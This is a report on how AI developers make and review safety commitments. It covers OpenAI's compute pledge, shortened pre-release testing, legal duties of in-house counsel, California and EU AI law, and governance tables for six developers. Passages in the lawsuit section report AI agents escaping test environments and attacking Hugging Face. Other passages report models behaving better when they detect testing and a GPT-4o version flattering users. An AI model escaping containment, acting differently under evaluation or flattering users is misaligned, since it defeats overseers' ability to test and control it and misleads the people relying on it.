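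### What the readings are worth

A lot depends on how the pledge is interpreted. As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge, and that amount then tripled every year.

| Year | Fleet | 20 units reserved throughout | 20 units in total, spread evenly | A continuing 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
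| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| Four-year total | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 800 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety researchers forty times as much as the least generous. Even under the middle reading, in which OpenAI sets aside a fixed 20 units, they have less than 1% of the fleet by the fourth year.

Tripling is a realistic assumption. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. One fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. This comparison is rough because electricity is not computing power and OpenAI may have counted "secured" capacity differently. Newer chips also do more computing per watt.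 The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's actual computing power grows around fourfold a year. At that rate, the 20 reserved units would fall to 0.3% of the fleet by year four.

In July 2023 a reviewer should probably have returned "can be kept with changes". OpenAI had the chips, since the pledge covered only what it had already secured, but it also needed them for other work. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes that more of it would have brought in customers faster, so every chip reserved for alignment meant lost sales. Two sentences could have covered the changes: "We have set aside N chips, a fifth of those running on 5 July 2023, for research on aligning superintelligent systems until July 2027. Only the board can release them for other work." If an executive had objected to the second sentence, the reviewer would have learned before the announcement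 that the company might move the chips to other work.

A slow start would have been reasonable. The team had about 25 people when it was disbanded, and a group that size might have wasted a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first month. Increasing the team's share as it hired would have avoided this waste. But the refused requests suggest that the team could have used more chips than it got.

The reviewer would also have needed to ask who would use the computing power if the researchers left. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a four-year pledge. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's count, only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained by that August. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and did not offer a different number. In February 2026 it also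 disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes as Superalignment's successor. Other teams can carry on the work, but someone outside any one team has to be responsible for the pledge if it is to survive a reorganisation.

Leike and Sutskever wrote, or at least signed, the 2023 announcement. Its promise was vague, even though they stood to gain most from a precise one. No source shows whether finance or infrastructure staff checked the figure. Expertise in alignment evidently doesn't make someone good at drafting a budget commitment, which is a reason to have a second reader even when the technical staff are enthusiastic.

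### How long the tests take

A launch date is also a promise about resources, mainly the working days of a few testers. In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch for GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new *Preparedness Framework*. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, found that testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

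A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said the week was long enough to complete the tests. But he said the timing was "squeezed" and the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

The preparedness team had done some sensible planning. In April its representative warned Murati and other leaders that time would be short, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the evaluations, booked human testers in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to read the results. The fallback was the best part of the plan, because it let the executives keep their launch date even if the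 results were bad. But it would work only if somebody recognised an alarming result within the week and the leaders were willing to switch.

The one-week figure covers only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, describes more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, working from early March to late June. They started well before the launch and were still learning about the voice features more than a month after it. OpenAI held back some multimedia features in the meantime. The final scores were low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium for persuasion, which was within the limit for release. So the rushed tests don't seem to have let a dangerous model through, though nobody could have known that when the company sent out the party invitations.

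The promise of more time may not have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some had less than a week, and one current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how much help someone determined to misuse them could get, but had done so only with older, weaker models. It added that testers sometimes received checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that OpenAI kept changing before release.

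OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no common standard required the special training, and that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI revised the framework the same month to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, alongside deeper reviews. Part of the fall in testing time since GPT-4 probably reflects learning, because testers no longer have to invent every test. But running thousands of known questions overnight doesn't shorten the week a biologist may need to think of a new one.

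Outside evaluators have continued to get less time to test models. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, while SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR and SecureBio test different things, so the figures don't form a neat trend. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days, and SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators cited in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

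SecureBio coped by reducing the scope of its assessment. Testers with a fixed deadline rarely finish late, because they drop tests until the rest fit. A reviewer will therefore learn more by asking what the testers left out than by asking whether they finished.

A fixed minimum testing period would protect against the worst cases. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that lawmakers bar a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, for at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90. A 10-day minimum is well short of what AEF-1 suggests, so a company could comply and still test too briefly. The alternative is to set a condition instead of a period. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. A condition adapts better to a difficult model, but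 it protects the testers' time only if the company is willing to move the launch date.

### A launch schedule that does not fit

Reviewers can often detect an impossible date with simple arithmetic. In an invented example, an executive has promised customers a new model in 15 working days.

| Step | Working days | Can start when | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | 3 | The model is ready | 3 |
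| Expert tests in biology and hacking | 8 | The model is ready | 8 |
| Fixes to the safeguards | 4 | Both sets of tests are over | 12 |
| Retest with the fixes in place | 4 | The fixes are finished | 16 |
| Safety Advisory Group review | 2 | The retest is over | 18 |
| Leadership's decision | 1 | The review is over | 19 |

The steps from the expert tests to the decision take 19 days, four more than the company has, because the retest has to wait for earlier steps. A manager who asks each team separately will conclude that 15 days is enough, since no single step takes more than eight.

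The chain also shows which remedies would help. Making the automated tests twice as fast would save no time, because they already finish five days before the expert tests. Adding biologists might save a day or two. Starting the expert tests on an earlier checkpoint could save more, but the final model might behave differently from that checkpoint. An outside evaluation lasting the 20 business days in AEF-1 would by itself be long enough to miss the date.

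Day 19 is also optimistic, because it assumes the retest passes. If the retest fails, the company needs another round of fixes and another retest, which adds eight days and moves the decision to day 27. The reviewer should give the executive both dates and, if anyone has a basis for estimating it, the likelihood of a failure.

Delay is the simplest choice. The executive tells customers that the model will arrive between day 19 and day 27, and accepts some embarrassment and lost revenue. Delay costs more if a contract includes penalties or a rival is about to launch something similar. Announcing only the earlier date would be a mistake, since the company might miss that date too and have to apologise again.

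Narrowing the release can keep it on schedule if the danger comes from a part that the company can remove. Suppose the expert tests end on day 8 and the only serious problem is that the model is too good at breaking into networks when connected to a tool for running code. Engineers switch the tool off in a day, and testers spend two days confirming that users can't get around the block. With two days for review and one for the decision, the model is ready on day 14. OpenAI did something like this when it held back GPT-4o's multimedia features. Narrowing the release wouldn't work if the problem were the model's knowledge of pathogens, which comes out in ordinary text. Also, a customer who had bought the model for the missing tool would reasonably say that the company had broken its promise.

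The company could also launch on day 15 and disclose that it had not finished the retest. In a similar case in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was unable to verify that the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model anyway. Disclosure lets customers take precautions and is much better than silence, but it doesn't protect someone who never reads the system card and is harmed by a stranger's use of the model. It may also break the company's own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for any model it rated "High" in a dangerous capability, and disclosing that evidence is missing doesn't meet that requirement.

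Narrowing is usually the best choice when it is technically possible, and delay is usually best when it isn't. Disclosure is suitable for minor gaps in a model that the company runs on its own servers and can withdraw within hours. It is a very poor choice when the company releases model weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Questions the check leaves open

A company may break a promise it is able to keep. The 20% pledge would have passed most feasibility tests, but according to the sources, the team lost out each quarter to people who wanted the same chips. A reviewer can at least name those people in advance and ask whether the executive is prepared to refuse them.

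Having enough time for testing doesn't guarantee that the tests measure the right thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and they may behave better as a result. Testers can also overlook a whole type of problem, as OpenAI's did in April 2025 before the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. More time helps with some of these problems, but for the others the reviewer has to report that nobody knows how to run the test yet.

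The check also cannot determine whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose the testers estimate a 1 in 500 chance that someone gets past the safeguards and does serious damage before the company can respond. Some executives would wait a month. Others would launch, pointing to the patients and businesses the model would help in that time. The testers are experts in estimating the risk, but that gives them no special authority to decide how to weigh it against the benefit to customers, especially when strangers would bear the harm. Staff can argue in a safety case that the risk falls below a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit. If the company's framework already contains one, the reviewer can point out that the launch would exceed it. Otherwise the reviewer should give the executive the estimate, say how uncertain it is, and make clear who would bear the harm.

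## Checking the promise against the law

A promise that outsiders can check is also easier to sue over. A date and named evaluators would have made Altman's September post more useful to the public but riskier for OpenAI. In-house lawyers therefore often push for vaguer phrases such as "we aim to", which courts tend to treat as sales talk. Vague wording protects the company less than it appears to, because a regulator can act on the overall impression a statement gives.

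### Whom the lawyer serves

An in-house lawyer's client is the company, not its chief executive. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, on which most states base their own rules, the lawyer represents the organisation "acting through its duly authorized constituents", such as directors, officers and employees. This distinction usually makes no practical difference, because executives have the authority to make decisions for the company. According to a comment attached to the rule, lawyers should accept such decisions "even if their utility or prudence is doubtful".

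The distinction matters once an executive's interests diverge from the company's. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over alleged harms from ChatGPT and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable too. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the defendants concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. No court has tested those allegations. In a case like this, the company might want to argue that its chief executive ignored advice, while he might want to argue that he followed it. A company lawyer who sees such a conflict has to tell the executive that the company is the client. Attorney-client privilege, which generally keeps legal advice out of court, also belongs to the company, so the board can disclose what an executive told the company's lawyers.

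### Reporting up the ladder

Model Rule 1.13 covers cases where a lawyer knows that someone in the company is doing, or plans to do, something that breaches a duty to the company or breaks the law in a way that could be blamed on the company. If the conduct is likely to injure the company substantially, the lawyer must take the matter to a higher authority, and to the board if the circumstances warrant it, unless the lawyer reasonably believes the company's interests don't require this.

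These conditions leave out a lot that a safety researcher would care about. Suspicion doesn't trigger the duty, although a lawyer can't avoid "knowing" something by ignoring the obvious. Harm to the public counts only if it also harms the company, for instance through a fine. A lawful promise that endangers the public may never trigger the duty, though the lawyer is free to raise it with the board.

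Securities lawyers have an additional duty. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules for lawyers who practise before it. Those rules cover companies with registered securities, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. They do not cover a private developer until it files to sell shares to the public.

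| | ABA Model Rule 1.13 | California's Rule 1.13 | SEC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | The lawyer knows of a violation likely to injure the company substantially | The lawyer knows of the conduct, and knows or reasonably should know that it is such a violation | Credible evidence that makes a material violation of securities law, or breach of fiduciary duty, reasonably likely |
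| Where the lawyer goes | Higher authority, up to the board if warranted | The same | The chief legal officer, then the board or a committee of independent directors |
| Going outside | The lawyer may, if the board fails to deal with a clear violation that is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially | The rule gives no permission | The lawyer may tell the SEC, mainly to prevent or repair serious financial harm to the company or its investors |

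California's rules matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco. A California lawyer may reveal a client's confidential information to prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. The Model Rules are broader, since they allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury whether or not anyone commits a crime. So a lawyer in San Francisco who believes a legal release will cause deaths can tell the board, but probably can't tell a regulator.

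A decent argument for this seemingly harsh restriction is that executives would show their lawyers far fewer draft promises if the lawyers could take them to the press. The Model Rule also makes it harder to silence a lawyer quietly, because a lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting a concern to higher authority within it must take reasonable steps to make sure the board learns of the dismissal.

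### How a promise becomes a liability

Consumer-protection law applies most broadly. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for violating an existing order.

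To decide whether a broken promise was deceptive, lawyers check the facts it implied when it was made, such as that the company intended to keep it and had some basis for thinking it could. Suppose a security team emails its chief executive on Monday that outsiders cannot have employee-like access, and on Tuesday the chief executive promises them that access. The email would be the most important document in the case because it would show that the chief executive had been told the company could not keep the promise.

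Securities law applies when people buy or sell shares, including shares in private companies. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, if the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Investors can still lose after showing that a statement was recklessly false. In the shareholders' suit over Musk's 2018 posts about taking Tesla private, the judge ruled before trial that Musk had recklessly made false statements, but in 2023 the jury found him not liable. Federal law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that are labeled as forecasts and come with meaningful warnings. Private companies don't get that protection, so their lawyers should be more cautious about a confident date for an "automated research intern".

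California has a law specifically for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Act protects employees who report serious dangers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The Act uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as OpenAI's framework for regulators, which is death or serious injury to more than 50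 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from certain kinds of incident, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and this exemption may be the best legal argument for internal review. A chief executive who sincerely believes a false post has acted in good faith, but will struggle to show that it was reasonable to publish it without asking anyone. Evidence that the security team checked the wording would help the executive's case, but evidence that the executive posted over the team's objections would leave that case much weaker than if there had been no review.

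The penalties are small for companies of this size. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, they go up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

An early dispute under the Act concerned how to read a company's own policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* required for a model rated "high" in cyber capability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and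 internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but a lawyer who read the framework as carefully as a contract would have seen both meanings before the release, and the company could have amended the text first. The Act allows amendments if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI instead clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model, which made the explanation look like an excuse.

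A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the rule on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The worry is fair, since the Act doesn't require executives to say anything candid in interviews. But it does limit how much a company can leave unsaid, because large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

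European rules make the safety framework a regulatory document. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The accompanying *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and give an unredacted copy to the European Commission's AI Office, which can then check executives' public promises against it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules or giving misleading information in response to a request.

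### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit's claims are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI's conduct, including misleading statements about safety, broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to show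 a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which may be why Bonta relied on older, more general laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models breaking out. It also says OpenAI described its experimental testing as strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks.

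According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in Avcioglu's report, OpenAI noticed first and alerted Hugging Face. The order of events matters a great deal to a claim of constant oversight.

OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators by giving them public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies this and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*,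 2026).

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting misleading statements by the number of people they reached could produce a very different total. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

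Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over relevant documents in discovery. An internal reviewer's written warning may therefore end up in front of a judge. Attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice and the answers, but copying a lawyer into an engineering memo doesn't make the memo privileged. Some executives will respond by asking staff to write less down. That would be a mistake and a disservice to the reviewers, since a company uses the same records to prove that its public statements were reasonable.

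### Twitter, late 2022

Twitter was already under a federal privacy order when Elon Musk bought it on 27 October 2022. That May it had agreed to pay $150 million for targeting ads using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts, which violated a 2011 FTC order. The new order required Twitter to assess the privacy and security risks of new or changed products before launching them. It also required regular outside assessments and an annual certificate of compliance from a senior manager.

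Musk laid off about half the staff within days and pushed for a rapid launch of a new Twitter Blue, which sold the blue tick that had marked verified accounts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, later reported that the company's trust and safety team had warned of impersonation in a seven-page document. Twitter launched the product on 9 November anyway. Impersonators bought ticks, and one posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced free insulin. Twitter suspended sign-ups within days. According to a September 2023 court filing by the Justice Department, former staff testified that the launch had moved too fast for the security and privacy review that company policy required.

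By 10 November, chief information security officer Lea Kissner, chief privacy officer Damien Kieran and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty had resigned. The Verge published a message in which a company lawyer warned colleagues that the new management wanted engineers to "self-certify" that they were complying with FTC requirements. Alex Spiro, Musk's lawyer, told employees that any liability belonged to the company, not to them.

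In December Musk gave outside writers access to internal records for a series called the Twitter Files. According to a February 2024 letter to Congress from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, staff testified that Musk wanted one writer to have full access, with "No limits at all". The company issued a laptop and an internal account, and planned to give the writer more privileges than ordinary employees had. Longtime security employees stepped in because they feared this would expose users' private data in breach of the order. In the end, employees searched the systems for the writers.

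The order gave the security staff several advantages that a company policy would not have. They could object by citing a federal order that bound Musk's company, which is much safer than telling a new owner he is wrong. They didn't need to win an argument about whether the Twitter Files were a good idea. Breaking the order could have cost more than $46,000 per violation, and Twitter had paid a penalty only seven months earlier. The FTC could also question employees under oath, so anyone who set up the account might later have had to explain why.

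But the same order had failed to slow Twitter Blue a month before. Part of the difference is probably that security staff controlled the accounts the writer needed and could offer Musk a substitute that gave him most of what he wanted, while nobody had a comparable substitute for launching Blue that week. The resignations had also drawn public attention, and the FTC had said it was watching Twitter with "deep concern". Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee thought the agency was harassing Musk for political reasons, and a regulator with this much power over a company could abuse it.

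OpenAI has accepted a comparable requirement. When it restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter summarising a Politico report. If Bonta wins the order he is asking for, OpenAI's security staff will be able to cite a court-ordered standard when an executive wants to start a test before the environment is ready.

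### What counsel can refuse, delay or only warn about

Lawyers must refuse to help with conduct that they know is criminal or fraudulent. If the security team has told a lawyer that nobody watches overnight tests, the lawyer cannot draft a sales document promising round-the-clock monitoring. This duty covers only the lawyer's own work, so the chief executive can still publish the promise without the lawyer's help. Unless the company has given counsel a veto over public statements, the lawyer's remaining option is to go to the board.

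A lawyer can usually delay a commitment only if company rules require a lawyer's approval, as many do for contracts. The lawyer can then withhold approval until someone answers a factual question or a specialist reads the text. The White House Accord would have justified a short delay, because a competition lawyer should review any plan for regular meetings between rivals before the company signs.

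When a promise is lawful but unwise, counsel can only warn about it, and there are many such promises. OpenAI's 20% pledge was vaguely worded, but that was not illegal. A lawyer reading the Pentagon contract could have confirmed that buying Americans' location records was legal, but its legality was what worried the critics.

Colleagues can mistake legal approval for a finding of safety. "Legal has cleared it" may mean only that no statute forbids the launch, or that the likely fine is tolerable. For example, a foreseeable risk of killing forty people falls below the Californian Act's threshold for catastrophic risk. Regulators also often leave the engineering to the company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI's senior lawyers over child safety in September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "We leave it to them for the how", as quoted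 in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). The lawyers could promise him a response without being able to tell whether a new safeguard would work.

Spoken approval makes the confusion worse, and people at OpenAI later disagreed about what its lawyers had advised on GPT-4 Turbo. A lawyer can prevent much of this by writing down what they did and didn't assess: "We compared this announcement with the framework dated 3 March and found no conflict. We have not assessed whether the safeguards work."

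## Who can stop a commitment when reviewers object

A lawyer's note that nobody has assessed the safeguards will prevent a misunderstanding, but a launch will stop only if someone with the authority to block it does so. At most AI developers, the chief executive or a senior colleague makes the final decision, and may also be the person who made the promise.

### One negative recommendation at OpenAI

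OpenAI's published rules are the easiest to trace. They are in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's charitable mission, found that the framework had not changed since April 2025. A rewrite is under way, but OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the same appendix for details of how the company governs deployment.

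Suppose a team at OpenAI wants to release a model that the company rates "High" for cyber capability, but testers have found that users can get around its safeguards. The company prepares two documents for the Safety Advisory Group: a Capabilities Report on what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest fixes. OpenAI's listed options do not include permanently refusing release, and the group is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group may send up a single recommendation even when its members disagree.

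The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. OpenAI did not name the members in the framework. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year veteran of the company, was the chair, though the post is meant to rotate. It is unclear who now prepares the group's evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

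So Altman could receive the finding and release the model the next day. In practice he would have to conclude that the safeguards were good enough after all, because the framework forbids deploying a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An override at OpenAI will therefore usually look like a disagreement about evidence, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from an ordinary approval.

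OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The appendix does not require leadership to record why it rejected the group's advice. The 2026 framework narrows this gap a little by having OpenAI document a justification for treating a model's risks as acceptable, "as informed by" the group's recommendations. But OpenAI could write a sound justification without mentioning that the group objected.

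*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, proposed that each of the four bodies in the process be able to veto a risky deployment, or to disagree without vetoing it. Vetoes would make reviewers harder to ignore. They would also let reviewers impose a delay without bearing any of its consequences, and an executive who appoints people with vetoes has a strong reason to choose agreeable ones. A rule requiring leadership to answer a negative recommendation in writing, and to send both documents to the board, would provide much of the benefit with less of that risk.

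### What the board committee can do

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's restructuring agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee a stronger power, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the framework's risk limits, so an executive cannot answer its objection by citing a passing score.

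The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, not to the company that sells the models. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that on safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all its meetings.

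The committee has used its power. In sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no pushback. This is the best evidence that somebody other than an executive can delay an OpenAI launch, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had said which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

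The committee may also be unaware of a dispute. Appendix B gives it "visibility into processes" and the right to ask questions, but does not require leadership to report when it rejects a recommendation. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If leadership rejects the advice of a Safety Advisory Group member, that member should find out whether the committee knows.

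It is less clear whether the approval right covers contracts and pledges. The agreement ties it to safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The Pentagon contract put models onto classified networks, so it looks like a deployment. Altman's promise of employee-like access for evaluators concerns a safety practice, which might be enough for the right to apply. The 20% computing pledge is a budget decision that affects safety, and a lawyer could argue either side. The approval right is in a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording and say whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon deal.

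### The other five developers

Most other companies publish less detailed rules. In the table, "not stated" refers only to the published document, and a company may have more detailed private rules.

| Developer and document | Who advises | Who decides | Who can override | Is an override recorded? | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and California agreement (October 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | The group's advice is; leadership's reasons for rejecting it need not be | Staff on request; the committee if it asks |
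| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Testing and safeguards teams, with internal and outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Not stated, including what happens if the two disagree | The decision and the comments go to the board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before deployment |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Teams that prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Governments, in some cases of serious risk |
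| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Teams that assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated, beyond general board oversight | Assessments are; overrides not stated | Internal audit and the board, through ordinary procedures |
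| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Authorities, if serious harm is imminent |

Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026), so a reviewer should check each row against the version in force before relying on it.

Under Anthropic's 2024 arrangement, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, must approve training and deployment decisions alongside the chief executive, whereas OpenAI's advisory group has only a right to be heard. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in 2024. A founder is harder to ignore than an employee on a one-year term, but also has a great deal to gain from the company's growth.

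The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's board. Under the 2024 policy, the trustees learn of a deployment decision before the company acts on it, which gives them time to object, but they cannot block the release. Their influence comes from their power to replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, and this is a slow way to respond to an imminent release.

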